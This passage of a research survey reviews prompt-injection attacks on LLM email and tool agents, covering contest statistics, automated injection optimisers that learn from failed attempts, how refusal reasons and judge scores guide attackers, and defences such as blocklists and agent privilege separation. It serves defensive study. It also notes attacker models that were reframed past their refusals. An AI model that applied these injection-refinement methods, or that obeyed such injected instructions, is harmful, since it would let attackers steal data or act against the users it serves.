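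The organisers hid the exact name of the email tool from entrants and added a random suffix to it. A tool call has to contain the tool's exact name, so an entrant who knew it could have written a finished call in the email for the model to copy. Without the suffix, entrants could have tried obvious names such as "send_email" until the website reported a tool call. The random suffix was too long to guess this way, so entrants had to get the model to write the call itself.

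### Why persuasive emails were easier to detect

The first phase ran until February 2025 and drew about 371,000 attempts. The assistant retrieved the entrant's email in about 363,000 of them. The table divides those emails by whether a defence detected them.

| Retrieved emails, phase 1 | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Number of emails | 183,000 | 180,000 |
| Emails that triggered the tool | 34,000 | 7,200 |
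| Share that triggered the tool | 19% | 4% |

Detected emails count as failures even if they triggered the tool. Of the 7,200 undetected emails that triggered it, about 3,000 also produced the right address and content. Only these emails, 0.8% of all attempts, fully succeeded.

Detected emails were more than four times as likely as undetected ones to trigger the tool. If detection had been unrelated to persuasion, both groups would have triggered it about 11% of the time, and roughly 20,000 undetected emails would have done so instead of 7,200. This is probably because wording that makes the model more likely to act, such as a blunt order to send an email or a forged role marker, is also easier to detect. Entrants who toned down an email to get it past the detector often made it too weak to make the model act.

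The table exaggerates this trade-off if many of the undetected emails were half-finished trials, which no detector would flag and no model would act on. The two groups may also contain different mixes of levels. A cleaner test would be to take emails that trigger the tool, reword each one until it passes the detector, and count how many still work.

The trade-off makes the search slower than in the example with four independent parts, because improving one stage can cause another to fail. It also makes the separate results more useful. Without them, an attacker couldn't tell whether a failed email needed a better disguise, because a detector caught it even though it triggered the tool, or a stronger instruction, because it passed unnoticed but did nothing.

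At the rates of the first phase, the formula for H(p) gives about 0.07 bits for learning only whether an attempt fully succeeded. Learning whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether a defence detected it and whether it triggered the tool gives about 1.6 bits, more than 20 times as much. Most of this comes from detection, because the emails were split almost evenly between detected and undetected. These figures are averages over all attempts, and an experienced entrant who could already predict that a crude email would be caught learned less from seeing it happen.

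An email can also influence a model without any of the wording that detectors look for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of ordinary business emails that differed in one clause. The clause was either a false claim that someone had authorised the assistant to reply or a remark that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked only for a summary, but Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied to 54% of the emails with the false claim and 50% of the others. Two of Meta's injection detectors could hardly tell the versions apart, with AUCs between 0.43 and 0.59. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random attack than to a random harmless text, so guessing gives 0.5.

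Sending an unneeded acknowledgement is a small mistake, and the assistant's instructions allowed it to act when that seemed appropriate. But the contest's first three scenarios also required little more than an unrequested confirmation email. An attacker who words the request as routine office business may be able to avoid the trade-off.

### How many attempts the first success took

*LLMail-Inject* reports how many attempts entrants made before they first beat each defence. The average was about 89 for the text classifier, 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the LLM judge. In each case the standard deviation was larger than the average.

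Such a wide spread shows that the chance of success varied. If every attempt had the same small chance, the standard deviation would be slightly smaller than the average. Some teams must have had much better chances than others, or their chances must have changed as they went along. The averages leave out entrants who never beat a defence, since they had no first success to count. This makes all three defences look weaker than they were, especially any that many entrants gave up on.

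The order of the three defences is more credible than the exact ratios. A language model judge can recognise that a politely worded email still asks for something the user did not want, whereas a classifier depends more on similar wording having appeared in its training data. The ratios are less reliable because a team could resend an email unchanged at the next level after it had worked at one, so the team's count at a later level partly reflects what it had learned before.

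None of these figures measures how much the feedback helped, because every entrant received the same five results. Entrants told only whether the full attack had worked might have needed ten times as many attempts against the judge, or hardly any more. Entrants also brought a good deal of prior knowledge. The second-placed team, from the security company Trend Micro, attributed its early lead to its experience of building injection detectors. To isolate the effect of feedback, an experiment has to give the same attackers feedback in some runs and withhold it in others, as later studies do.

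The counts are also more relevant to attackers who practise on a private copy, because someone would probably notice 500 suspicious emails to one employee long before one succeeded.

### A blocklist made from successful attacks

The contest also gave the organisers the text of every email and a record of how far each one got. They used these to prepare a second phase, which opened on 13 March 2025 with two of the four scenarios and $6,000 in prizes.

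The organisers' main addition was a blocklist of attacks that had succeeded in the first phase. Entrants could have evaded a list of exact copies by changing a word, so the organisers designed theirs to catch paraphrases as well. They had to choose how similar a new email could be to an old attack before it was blocked, with a threshold strict enough to stop rewritten attacks but loose enough to let through ordinary mail that resembled one. They chose the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to keep the rate of a given type of error below a set limit.

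They also rewrote the LLM judge's instructions, using attacks that had got past it. They installed the latest version of Prompt Shields, moved TaskTracker to newer language models and added a step that cleaned the text of incoming emails. They changed the system prompt and the simulated user's request to discourage the model from following instructions in emails.

Nobody in the second phase beat GPT-4o mini with all the defences stacked. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, compared the two phases across all levels:

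| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Escaped detection | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| Triggered the tool | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Fully succeeded | 0.81% | 0.34% |

The share of full successes fell by more than half, although the share that escaped detection hardly changed. The organisers changed too much at once for the fall to be attributed to any single measure. The new prompts, which made the model less likely to act, may have contributed more than the blocklist and the improved detectors. But if entrants got past the new detectors only by weakening their emails, the detectors would also have reduced the number of tool calls without detecting more attacks. The second phase also had fewer scenarios and a different set of entrants.

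### How well old attacks predict new ones

Defenders who use a blocklist assume that future attacks will resemble past ones. Hashmi and colleagues tested a related assumption by training simple classifiers to predict from an email's words how far an attack would get. When they trained and tested on randomly mixed emails, the classifier for tool calls had an F1 score of 0.53. When they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, the score fell to 0.08. The score for the full-success classifier fell from 0.17 to zero, and choosing the best threshold in hindsight raised it only to 0.02. Defenders who test a detector on a random sample of known attacks can therefore badly overestimate how well it will work against later attacks.

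A classifier trained on the first phase to predict which retrieved emails would escape detection had an AUC of 0.455 in the second, slightly worse than guessing. Emails that resembled the undetected ones from the first phase were a little more likely to be caught in the second. That is consistent with the organisers having updated their defences against those emails. Returning entrants would therefore have found the emails that escaped detection in the first phase a poor guide to what would escape it in the second.

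Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the later stages are easier to predict. Once an email has triggered the tool, their classifier for whether the address is right keeps an F1 score of 0.94 in the second phase, but its AUC is only 0.63. This combination usually means that the address is right in nearly every example, so a classifier can get a high F1 score by always predicting that it is. The researchers advise checking the address and content of an outgoing email before sending it. This doesn't depend on the classifier, because a program can compare the address with the user's request directly.

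Training a detector on attacks alone can also make it flag harmless text that resembles them. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on the contest's emails and BIPIA, a public collection of indirect injections, then tested it on 339 harmless texts containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". It flagged 65% of them, but only 0.6% after the researchers added similar harmless texts to the training data. The contest could not supply many such texts, because nearly everything entrants sent was an attack. A company that builds a blocklist from its own incident records will have the same problem unless it also collects legitimate mail that looks suspicious.

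### The same emails against newer models

Researchers have since sent the contest's emails to newer models, with widely differing results. In the organisers' replay, 47% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, ran the same model inside OpenClaw, the open-source agent, without any added defence, and 649 of 22,899 attacks (2.8%) succeeded.

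The two tests used different emails and set-ups, so neither figure is a general failure rate for the model. Cheng and Tsao drew their emails from 41,173 first-phase attacks that they call successes, and removed duplicates. That number matches the count of all emails that triggered the tool, including the 34,000 that a defence detected, rather than the 3,000 or so full successes. The emails are suitable for testing a model without detectors, since each had made an older model call the tool at least once. But many entrants had tailored their emails to the contest's assistant, and the same wording may not work on an agent with other tools and instructions.

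Replays also gave different results for SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to resist injections. In the organisers' replay, 32% of the attacks succeeded against it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried 4,300 of the contest's emails on it with a different prompt, and it never sent an email. Ordinary Llama never sent one either, so the extra training doesn't explain the zero rate. Their prompt told the agent to summarise the emails and report anything suspicious, which may have made both models more likely to resist the attacks. The replays suggest that an assistant's instructions can matter as much as the model behind it.

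The two models responded differently to injections they did not obey. Llama warned the user about 90% of the injections, while SecAlign warned about only 55%. An attacker who cannot read the replies would not be able to tell the two models apart. When SecAlign gives no warning, the user may not notice an attack in progress.

Cheng and Tsao also tested a structural defence on the 649 attacks that had worked. They split the assistant into two agents. The first reads incoming emails and writes a summary but has no tool for sending anything. The second can send emails but sees only the summary. With this split, two attacks succeeded. When the first agent also had to write its summary in JSON, with fixed fields for the sender, subject and main points, none did. With the JSON format but no split, 92 attacks succeeded.

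Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because the researchers chose attacks that had each worked once and do not report how many would have worked again on the undivided assistant. But chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 649 to two. The number clearly fell because an agent without a sending tool cannot send an email, however persuasive the injection. The summary is still a weak point, since traces of the injection appeared in 64% of the JSON summaries and the researchers had set the program that checks them to record these traces but not block them. An attacker targeting the second agent could try to write an email whose summary reads like a request from the user.

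Nobody made that attempt, because a replay uses fixed emails, and no one revises and resends the ones that fail, as the contest's entrants did tens of thousands of times. A low success rate in a replay therefore shows that old attacks have stopped working, but not that new ones would be hard to find. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report that fixed attacks succeeded against one email assistant less than 1% of the time, while an automated process that kept revising its claims about who was asking, and with what authority, succeeded 96.7% of the time.

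## Automated attackers that learn from failed injections

A program that keeps revising its injections, like Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's, needs information about what to change. When nearly every attempt fails, one more failure provides almost none. It doesn't show whether the model overlooked the instruction, recognised it as an attack, or began to follow it and made a mistake.

Researchers have tried several ways to learn more from failed injections. A second model can compare failed attempts, a program can diagnose each one, and a target that explains its refusal may reveal what triggered it.

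### The bits-per-query bound

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate the number of attempts an attacker needs to the information in each response. Their formula is

N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

- N is the expected number of queries.
- T is the fact the attacker wants to learn, such as whether a certain kind of attack works.
- Z is everything the attacker can observe after one query. This may be only the answer, or it may include the model's reasoning or the probability it gave to each token.
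- I(Z;T) is the mutual information between the two, meaning the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T.
- ε is the risk of a wrong conclusion that the attacker accepts.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a filter reacts to urgent wording, and considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. If each response indicates the right answer 75% of the time, I(Z;T) is 1 − H(0.75), or 0.19 bits. To be 99% sure, the attacker needs about 6.64/0.19, or 35, queries according to the formula. If the responses are right only 60% of the time, each provides 0.029 bits, and the attacker needs about 229 queries. Raising the required certainty from 99% to 99.99% has a smaller effect, doubling the number of queries.

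Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a minimum, but an attacker can use fewer queries by counting the responses in favour of each answer and stopping when one is far enough ahead. If responses are right 75% of the time, stopping at a lead of five takes about ten queries on average and gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, keeping the error rate below 1% requires a lead of 12, which takes about 59 queries on average. Both numbers are far below the formula's, but the second is about six times the first, close to the formula's ratio of 6.5. If a response always reveals the answer, it carries 1 bit and one query is enough, while the formula gives seven. The formula is therefore useful for estimating how the number of queries scales, with half the information per query requiring roughly twice as many queries, but it doesn't give an exact count.

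The proof assumes that T stays fixed while the attacker makes queries, and that the responses are independent and follow the same probabilities each time. To show that an attacker can achieve the bound, it also assumes that T has two equally likely values. Guessing a filter's rule fits these assumptions fairly well as long as the operator doesn't change the rule. Searching for a working injection fits them less well, because each revision is a new text with its own chance of success. The attacker can also be certain that one wording fails without knowing which wording would work.

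Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried to extract system prompts, to jailbreak the models and to recover texts that researchers had made the models forget. An attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and seeing the full reasoning to a few dozen. The experiments did not cover indirect injection, and even a product's own user often cannot see the probabilities or the full reasoning.

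Doubling the information in the responses roughly halved the number of queries for two methods that revise each query based on the last response. A third method paraphrased the same requests until one worked, and its query count hardly depended on how much the responses revealed.

### Comparing two failed attempts

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, present AutoInject, which trains a small language model to write injections. They tested it on AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents do banking, book travel, handle office documents and send Slack messages. A program counts an attack as successful only if the agent takes a particular action with the right details, such as transferring money to a given account.

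The small model adds an ending of up to 30 tokens to a fixed injection. It writes eight endings at a time, and the attacker tries each on the target. The training method then compares each ending's reward with the group's average and makes the better endings more likely. If all eight fail and earn nothing, the model learns nothing because their rewards are all the same.

AutoInject therefore adds a grade to the reward. A second model, usually GPT-4o mini, compares the new ending with the best one so far, given the attacker's goal and the user's task. The grade is the probability it assigns to the new ending being the more likely to succeed. Eight failures might now get grades between 0.2 and 0.7, so the training method can learn from the differences between them. The grade's weight starts at 0.8, compared with 0.7 for an actual success and 0.3 for completing the user's task. It falls to 0.1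 in the second half of the search, when actual successes should be more common.

The second model compares two texts without reading the agent's replies, so its grade can't reflect how either attempt failed. The grade reflects a general judgment of what makes an injection effective. The attacker still learns from the target only whether the attack worked and whether the agent completed the user's task.

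The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. AutoInject and a simpler program each had up to 260 attempts per combination of user task and injection. The simpler program used the same rewards but randomly changed 30% of the tokens in the best ending.

| Target | Best fixed template | Random changes | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
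| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |

The first three rows cover 949 combinations and the last covers 144 banking cases. Random changes are a fairer baseline than a fixed template, which cannot make use of 260 attempts. Against GPT-4.1-nano, random changes account for nearly all of AutoInject's advantage over the best template.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of AutoInject to see what each contributed. On the banking cases, it succeeded against GPT-5-nano 36.6% of the time with the grades and 25.0% without them. When the researchers kept the grades but stopped training the small model, the rate was 19.4%, only slightly above the 17.4% it reached with neither, so the grades were useful mainly for training. Against GPT-4.1-nano, which was easier to attack, removing the grades lowered the rate only from 97.7% to 95.1%, presumably because AutoInject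 succeeded often enough to learn from its successes alone.

AutoInject succeeded in seven of 32 difficult cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model given extra training to resist injections, while the best template succeeded in one.

AutoInject needs feedback on whether each attempt worked. An outside attacker can sometimes find this out, for instance when a payment arrives, but would not normally know whether the agent also completed the user's task, which AutoInject was told in these tests. The attacker could instead prepare an ending on another model and reuse it.

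To test this, the researchers optimised endings against GPT-5-nano and used them unchanged on other models. In eight cases from all four areas, the endings worked 48% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 16 banking tasks with a single injected goal, they worked 45% of the time on GPT-4o mini but less than 2% on Gemini. In the eight cases, the attack also reduced the share of users' tasks that Gemini completed from 50% to 7%, which a victim might well notice.

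### Diagnosing each failure

The attacker in *IterInject* can watch the agent's visible steps and uses them to work out how an attempt failed. After each attempt, a program with fixed rules assigns one of four labels:

- Success: the agent took the action the attacker wanted.
- Partial: it took part of the action, for example by collecting private data without sending it.
- Detected: its reply contains signs of a refusal, such as "malicious" or "cannot".
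- Ignored: none of these happened.

The program adds a short explanation. A language model, the optimiser, then rewrites the payload using the label, the explanation, the agent's full response and the history of earlier attempts. With four possible labels, a label can carry at most 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for success or failure. As in LLMail-Inject, the label also suggests whether the payload needs a better disguise or a stronger instruction.

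The attack starts from a set of disguises, such as a fake error message or a configuration setting. After a batch of failures, it can create a new disguise based on the most common label. For instance, if any attempt partly worked, it combines the most effective fragments.

The researchers compared this method with the fixed prompts that come with AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another set of agent tests. They also compared it with their own version of AgentVigil, an automated attacker that shortens, expands, rephrases and combines payloads without diagnosing their failures. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, over 510 cases on AgentDojo and 248 on InjecAgent.

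| Target and benchmark | Fixed prompts | AgentVigil | *IterInject* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, AgentDojo | 11.6 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, AgentDojo | 16.1 | 23.1 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgentDojo | 32.9 | 39.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, AgentDojo | 26.3 | 29.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM-5.1, InjecAgent | 0.0 | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, InjecAgent | 2.0 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, InjecAgent | 3.2 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
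| Qwen3.5-27B, InjecAgent | 3.6 | 53.6 | 64.5 |

Diagnosis did better than general rewriting in some rows but not in others. The two programs may also have had different numbers of attempts. On AgentDojo, the published algorithm allows up to seven versions of each of ten disguises, while AgentVigil had seven rounds of three rewrites.

Across the four models on AgentDojo, 443 attacks worked with the original prompt, and refinement added another 190 after an average of 2.3 rewrites. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, refinement added 15 percentage points to the success rate without a defence, but less than 4 points under any of the four defences tested. With a filter that isolates tool calls from untrusted content, all three attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time.

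To measure the contribution of each part, the researchers ran reduced versions of the attack on Qwen3.5-27B, using the InjecAgent cases.

| Version | Harmful action | Private data collected and sent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0% | 6% |
| Refinement only | 18% | 11% |
| Disguise only | 24% | 19% |
| Disguise and refinement | 67% | 34% |
| Disguise, refinement and full history | 69% | 60% |

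Refinement was much more effective when it started from a well-disguised injection. Including the history of earlier attempts made little difference for single harmful actions, but it nearly doubled the success rate for data theft. The researchers suggest that the optimiser can use the history to identify which step of a two-step attack had already worked.

None of these versions refines a payload based only on the fact that it failed, so the table doesn't separate the value of the diagnosis from the value of more attempts. An experiment called CoER separates the two more directly by withholding the feedback.

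The researchers also examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B in 90 attacks. Successful injections received more attention in layers 31 to 47 of the model's 64 layers. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token. Blocking attention to the payload in those layers changed the outcome of nine of 28 successful attacks, compared with four when it was blocked in earlier layers. The model's predictions were confident when an attack fully succeeded or fully failed, and uncertain when it partly succeeded. The researchers infer that the model switches from refusal to compliance at a threshold. If so, an attempt that nearly reaches the threshold can look the same to an attacker as one that falls far short, and a partial success is a valuable clue that the attempt is close.

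### Testing the method on Claude Code

In a further test, the researchers attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They ran it on MiniMax-M2.1, another company's model, and set it to approve every tool call automatically, which removed the permission requests that let a user stop an action. The test therefore evaluates Claude Code's surrounding software without that safeguard and provides little evidence about Anthropic's own models. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 only as the optimiser that rewrote the payloads.

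The user asked the agent to summarise a file that contained the injection. The researchers paired each of nine goals with 39 disguises and allowed up to ten versions of each pair, for a maximum of 390 attempts per goal. They designed 12 of the disguises after intercepting Claude Code's network traffic to study its system prompt and message formats.

The full method achieved five of the nine goals, while a plain instruction achieved one. Disguises alone achieved two, as did refinement alone. The full method got the agent to repeat a phrase, read a sensitive file, reveal environment variables (settings that often include passwords), call one of its skills and make a network request. The attack never fully succeeded in getting the agent to run a shell command or to write, create or modify files.

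A goal counted as achieved if any of the 39 disguises worked. Of the 351 pairs of goal and disguise, 46 succeeded, and 33 of those only made the agent repeat a harmless phrase. For the other eight goals, 13 of 312 pairs succeeded, or about 4%, even with detailed feedback and ten tries.

One of the successful revisions shows how the feedback can help. The original payload was an order to say only a certain phrase, and the agent partly complied. A more forceful order did no better. The third version described the phrase as the required format of the reply, and the agent produced it.

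### The target's reasons for declining

An attacker can learn which part of an injection to change when the system gives a reason for refusing it. In *ContextLure*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded such reasons in a study of attackers who can read a user's earlier, harmless conversation with an agent. The attacker cites one fact from the conversation to justify an unauthorised action. For example, if an earlier payment failed, the injection might present a transfer to the attacker as the fix.

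When an agent declined and gave a reason, the researchers kept its exact words. They noted whether it objected to the cited fact, to the supposed connection between the fact and the action, or to the action itself. They separately recorded generic refusals and failures without a stated reason.

These objections call for different revisions. If the agent replies that no payment failed, the attacker needs another fact. If it replies that a failed payment is no reason to pay somebody new, the attacker can keep the fact and look for a better way to connect it to the new payment. If it objects to any transfer the user hasn't approved, a new fact probably won't help. When all three objections are equally likely, a refusal that identifies the objection provides log₂ 3, or about 1.6, more bits than "I can't help with that."

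Han and colleagues used the reasons only to analyse the attacks afterwards. Their attacker had one injection per case and received no feedback, so the study doesn't measure how much the reasons would help with a second attempt.

On Qwen3.5-27B, the attack still succeeded more often than AgentDojo's own prompts, in 33.8% of cases compared with 20.3%. On InjecAgent, the rates were 87.3% and 40.8%. The abstract gives a success rate of 67.4% on AgentDojo, but the results for Qwen3.5-27B list 67.4% as the share of user tasks the agent completed.

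The researchers compared three styles of justification with a plain request written without access to the conversation, using the same cases for each. In 74 AgentDojo cases, a style that stressed urgency raised the success rate by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 28), while the other two made no clear difference. In 198 InjecAgent cases, all three raised it by 40 points or more.

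An outsider who sends an email usually cannot read the earlier conversation, but much of the attack's success does not depend on it. In another AgentDojo test, the full attack succeeded 44.6% of the time. The rate fell to 38.0% without the fact from the conversation, and to 29.5% when the injection included the fact but not the persuasive rewriting.

### Judges that predict success wrongly and attackers that refuse

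Automated attackers often use a language model to grade their attempts, and its grades can be wrong. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) measured this in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, using Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, an attacker model writes several injections, and a judge model scores the agent's first response to each from 1 to 10. The program keeps up to eight of the best injections and prompts the attacker model for variations. The attacker model receives the score and the agent's full reply and tool calls, which is much more information than the sender of an email would have.

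The researchers chose 80 combinations of user task and injection from AgentDojo and ran the search four times on each, with roughly a hundred injections allowed per run. With GPT-5 as the attacker model, injections for a single combination succeeded 44.6% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 11.2% for a plain instruction. Against GPT-5 itself, the injections succeeded only 4.5% of the time.

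The judge, GPT-5-mini, identified every attack that worked but often predicted success for attacks that failed. When it predicted success, it was right 52.3% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 29.4% for GPT-5. Its overall accuracy for GPT-5 was 85.9%, but by these figures a judge that always predicted failure would have been about 94% accurate. The judge gives higher scores when an agent appears to intend to comply, but an agent can announce an action and then carry it out incorrectly. A search guided by such scores wastes attempts on variations of injections that don't work. AutoInject's judge has even less information because it reads only the injections, though it has less influence as real successes accumulate.

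Models with safety training may also refuse to write injections. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, about 47% of outcomes were empty or contained a refusal instead of an injection. Sometimes the model wrote text in the right format that warned the target not to trust it. The researchers then presented the work as a defensive security assessment and had the judge give the lowest scores to injections that the target refused. These changes reduced the share of empty or refused outcomes to about 23%.

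A more capable attacker model made better use of the same kind of feedback. The researchers also looked for injection wording that would work across many tasks. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, these injections succeeded 10.7% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 0.4% of the time against GPT-5. With GPT-5 as the attacker, the rates were 45.2% and 4.7%. Results from an older attacker model may therefore underestimate what a newer one could do with the same feedback.

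More information about the target does not always produce better injections. Hofer and colleagues also tested GCG, a method that uses a model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. GCG had far more information than TAP, but its best result against Qwen3-4B was 24.1%. In a smaller test, choosing the changes at random worked about as well as using the calculations. The bits-per-query formula measures how much a signal reveals about success, but an attacker must also be able to use that information to improve the injection.

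Injections prepared with GCG on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22 to 36% of the time against larger Qwen models, but less than 2% against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AutoInject's suffixes transferred better between models from different companies in some tests, so transfer depends on the attack method as well as the models.

GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of carrying out the injected action. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 also consistently asked for clarification. The benchmark counts this as a failed attack because nobody is there to answer. In real use, the question would go to the user, who might notice the problem or simply approve.

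### Feedback that an outsider would not have

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, tested defences against an adaptive attacker who knows the user's task and the defence, and who watches the agent run and the defence react. They call such an attacker unlikely in practice and use it as a stress test.

AttriGuard, the researchers' own defence, reruns each step of the agent's work after weakening any instructions in the outside text. If a tool call disappears in the rerun, the outside text probably caused it, and AttriGuard blocks the call. The researchers tested AttriGuard and three other defences on 61 AgentDojo cases. Their automated attacker had 200 attempts per case, a description of the defence, a list of blocked calls and the defence's intermediate decisions.

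| Defence, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |

The MELON defence stopped every fixed attack but only 11 of the 61 adaptive ones. The median successful attack took between 5 and 22 attempts, depending on the defence. Raising the limit to 500 attempts increased the attack success rate by at most eight percentage points.

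The adaptive attacker had several advantages, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A criminal practising on his own account could see any blocked calls the product displays, but could see the defence's intermediate decisions only if the operator exposed them. FORK tests how much a guardrail's explanations alone can help an attacker.

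## What happens when the attacker's feedback is removed

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacker with and without information about its failed injections, as part of a larger project to train an attacker and an agent against each other.

### An attacker that revises during the task

The target was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, acting as an agent. Each of the 1,187 cases paired a user's task, in an area such as banking, travel or shopping, with an unrelated goal for the attacker. The attacker was a copy of the same model with extra training in writing injections. It could add text to up to three of the tool results that the agent read during a task. Before each injection, it received:

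- the exact tool call or output that it had to bring about
- the harmless text surrounding the injection
- up to 6,000 characters of the session's visible record, including the user's request and the agent's messages and tool calls
- its earlier injections in the same task, with a note that they had failed and the start of what the agent did next.

The attacker never saw the agent's private reasoning or system prompt but, like the attacker in *IterInject*, it still knew much more than a stranger who sends an email.

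In one shopping task, the agent decided to "search more broadly" after the first injection. The attacker used this in its next injection, claiming that the search results were incomplete and that the full catalogue was locked until the agent completed a verification procedure, which contained the malicious action.

### What the attacker lost without feedback

Zhang and colleagues repeated the 1,187 cases five times, hiding different information from the attacker. The last column leaves out cases in which the agent never read a tool result that the attacker could alter.

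| Information the attacker had | Successes | Success rate | Rate in cases it could attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 460 | 38.75% | 40.03% |
| No view of the agent's latest behaviour | 437 | 36.82% | 38.03% |
| History from other tasks in place of its own | 427 | 35.97% | 37.23% |
| No record of its own earlier attempts | 425 | 35.80% | 38.81% |
| No session record and no history | 351 | 29.57% | 30.47% |

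With no session record and no history, the attacker succeeded 109 fewer times. This drop of 9.2 percentage points is 4.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But removing the session record took away more than feedback, because the record also showed what the user wanted and what the agent was doing. The attacker was warned in its instructions that agents ignore injections unrelated to their current task, and without the record it was harder to relate an injection to the task. This would have weakened even the first injection, before there were any failures to learn from.

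Another test suggests that the lost context mattered. With all the information available, an attacker limited to one injection succeeded 28.6% of the time, and one allowed three succeeded 39.3% of the time. Three injections without the session record did only about as well as one injection with it. The attacker's injections were probably weaker from the start without the record, because if the first had been equally good in both cases, the other two would have added only one percentage point.

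The three smaller drops, of 1.9 to 3.0 points, could easily be due to chance, since they are between 1.0 and 1.5 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. Every run used the same cases, so a paired comparison, which looks at how each case changed, might give a clearer answer. For example, the loss of 35 successes without a record of earlier attempts would be statistically significant if fewer than about 320 cases had changed outcome between the two runs. If the outcomes were unrelated, about 556 would have changed. The researchers give only totals, from one random seed. One repeat of the full-information run came within half a point of the original, which is weak evidence that the totals are fairly stable.

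Part of the loss of 35 successes is also unrelated to memory. Based on the published rates, the attacker had a chance to inject in about 1,095 cases when it had no record of its attempts, compared with 1,149 when it had full information. What the attacker remembers cannot affect whether the agent reaches the first injection. At the full-information success rate, 54 more chances would have produced about 22 more successes. In cases where the attacker could inject, the success rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points.

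The attacker did 2.8 points worse with history from the wrong task, about the same drop as with no record of its own attempts. It still succeeded 76 more times than when it had neither a session record nor history. Perhaps the details of earlier failures matter little as long as the attacker knows the user's task. Or perhaps any record of failure, even from another task, makes the attacker vary its approach.

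A better test would hide the attacker's earlier attempts and the agent's reactions to them, but still show the user's request and the agent's ordinary work. The drops from hiding each separately add up to 4.9 points. Hiding both together might cause a larger drop, because the agent's reaction often reveals what the attempt was, so each can partly replace the other. On the present evidence, feedback about failures could contribute anywhere from almost nothing to 9 points.

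### What feedback is worth to the best possible attacker

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the value of feedback. Suppose the agent, the tasks and the number of injections are fixed. An attacker with feedback can always ignore it, so every strategy open to an attacker without feedback is also open to one with it. Therefore:

best success rate with feedback ≥ best success rate without feedback

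An attacker may succeed no more often with feedback than without it, for instance if the agent ignores every injection. The argument also does not quantify the gain from feedback, unlike Kaneko and Baldwin's bits-per-query formula.

The inequality holds for the best possible attackers, but a trained attacker may use feedback badly. After each failure, the CoER attacker was instructed to try a completely different approach, which is poor advice if the last injection almost worked.

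The experiment also hid feedback from an attacker that had trained with it, so some of the drop in performance may have come from unfamiliar inputs. An attacker trained without feedback might have done better. Chen and colleagues tested the value of AutoInject's grades more fairly by training the attacker without them.

### Hiding only the agent's reasoning

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed a narrower kind of feedback in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They used 16 attacking agents that worked in pairs, shared notes and could look up the best injections found so far. The agents tried to get the target to make harmless but irrelevant tool calls, such as recording someone's blood pressure while it was booking a tutor. Each attempt scored between 0 and 1, with 0.4 for calling the right tool and the rest for the right arguments.

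In 100 scenarios with up to 150 attempts each, hiding the target's reasoning lowered the attackers' success rate from 39% to 27% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 8% to zero against Gemini 4 Argon. Against two older Gemini models, the difference was only two points. The drop for Argon is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.007 by Fisher's exact test). The 12-point drop for 3.8 Flash is less certain, at 1.8 standard errors. The attackers saw the target's actions and the scores in both conditions.

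A more capable attacker more than made up for the hidden reasoning. When Kurakin and colleagues kept the target's reasoning hidden but switched the attackers from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon, the success rate rose from 27% to 66% against 3.8 Flash and from zero to 13% against Argon. With up to 320 attempts, these attackers succeeded against Argon in 34% of scenarios. The researchers had turned off Google's defences outside the model, so these rates may not apply to Google's products.

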